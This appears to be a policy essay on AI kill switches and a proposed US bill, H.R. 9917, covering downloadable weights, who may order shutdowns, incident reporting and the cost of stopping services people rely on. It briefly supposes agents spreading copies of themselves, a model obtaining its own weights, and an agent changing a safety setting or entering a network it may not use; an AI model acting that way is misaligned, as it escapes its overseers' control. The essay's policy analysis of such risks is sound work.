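A large AI model is much harder to copy than a worm. A model made of a trillion one-byte numbers takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and few computers could run it. An agent could spread more easily by copying only the short script that operates it, with every copy using the same model over the internet. The company that runs the model could then stop all the copies by cutting off their accounts.

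Downloadable weights remove that central point of control. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it has published, it could close its own service and delete the download page, but it could not recall the copies other people already had. Those people could each switch off their own copy, but Moonshot would not know who they all were, and some might have downloaded the model because of that ability.

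H.R. 9917 would do little about such copies. It exempts anyone who runs or offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A business that ran a downloaded model would be subject to the bill only if it offered the model to others and earned $500 million from it. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers release their weights. But a wider definition would only require more companies to have a switch, and would not help anyone find a copy on someone else's computer.

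Keep-alive chips could also stop downloaded models if the people running those models had no other chips. Otherwise, the last reliable chance to stop a downloadable model is before its developer publishes it.

Publishing the weights also helps in an emergency. A hospital with its own copy can keep working when the developer's service goes down or a government orders that service to close. This protects the hospital from a mistaken shutdown, but it also means that nobody can stop a criminal's copy.

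### Who would use the switch?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 does name the Secretary of Homeland Security as the official who would use it. But the Commerce Department has already stopped two models under a different law, and California wants a similar power, so a company could receive conflicting instructions.

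The bill is vaguer about what an order would shut off and when. "Shut down such technology" could mean one version of a model or every product a company has built on it. A loss-of-control scenario could be a model obtaining its own weights, or an agent changing a safety setting to finish a routine job. The requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent the worst overreactions, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate, and the company would have to obey while it appealed.

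Vermeer doubts that people would use even a good switch. "The incentives are just not aligned", he told Hall, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position. A company that stops its model loses revenue immediately and may lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm it prevents might have fallen on other people.

The sponsors' answer is to make the switch compulsory and let the government order its use. Their supporters also think it would be good for business. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, head of The AI Policy Network, compares such controls to the brakes that let drivers go fast. He expects developers who have them to win customers in markets where mistakes are costly. This is a good reason to build a switch, but Vermeer's doubt is about using it. A bank may choose a supplier because its agents are easy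 to stop, and still complain when the supplier stops them at a busy time.

A government order would overcome a company's reluctance only if the government knew about the incident. The government would often depend on the company to report it, and the company would have 15 days to do so and good reason to fear that a report would lead to a shutdown. The bill reduces one deterrent to reporting by exempting the information from public-records laws, and it lets officials investigate and demand documents. Even so, California's proposed 48-hour deadline would suit an emergency much better, provided that the company recognised the incident.

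Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. They need to decide beforehand what to do when a system misbehaves. Nitzberg adds that the people in charge may have to act before they have all the information. A written rule would help them. For example, it could require staff to suspend any agent found on a network it has no permission to use, and to investigate afterwards.

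### Stopping a service that people need

Officials would also hesitate to shut down a model that many people relied on. The model's work would still need doing after the chips stopped, much as a reactor's decay heat still needs removing after the control rods go in. Hospitals would still have to book appointments and companies would still have to pay their staff, but the people who used to do these jobs may have moved on.

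Customers could switch to another company's model, but perhaps not all at once. Suppose three companies each have enough chips for 100 units of work and normally handle 80. If one has to stop, its customers bring 80 units to the other two, which together have room for only half of that. If the remaining companies accepted the rest anyway, their own customers would face delays too.

An earlier version of the same model would avoid this shortage, because it could run on the chips the shutdown freed. It would be a poor substitute if it had the same fault, or if customers' software relied on abilities that only the newer version had. The company would also have to keep the old version ready to run and test it from time to time.

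H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider backups, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies. It does not explicitly require the Secretary to consider these before issuing an emergency order, although an order that cut off a power grid's control software would be hard to defend as proportionate. The June order to Anthropic showed that a stop can affect people it does not target, since a restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans.

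Slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities would do less damage than shutting it down, so officials might be quicker to try it. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, slowing it to 60 gives the people watching it ten times as long to respond to each one. But slowing every user's agents would make the service useless for many customers, and an agent that needed only one more action to cause serious harm could still take it.

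The organisations that use AI have to do some of the preparation themselves. A hospital can keep a second supplier, or have its staff practise booking appointments by hand for a day each year. These precautions cost money every year and may never be needed, so many customers will skip them unless a regulator or an insurer insists. H.R. 9917 does not require customers to take them.
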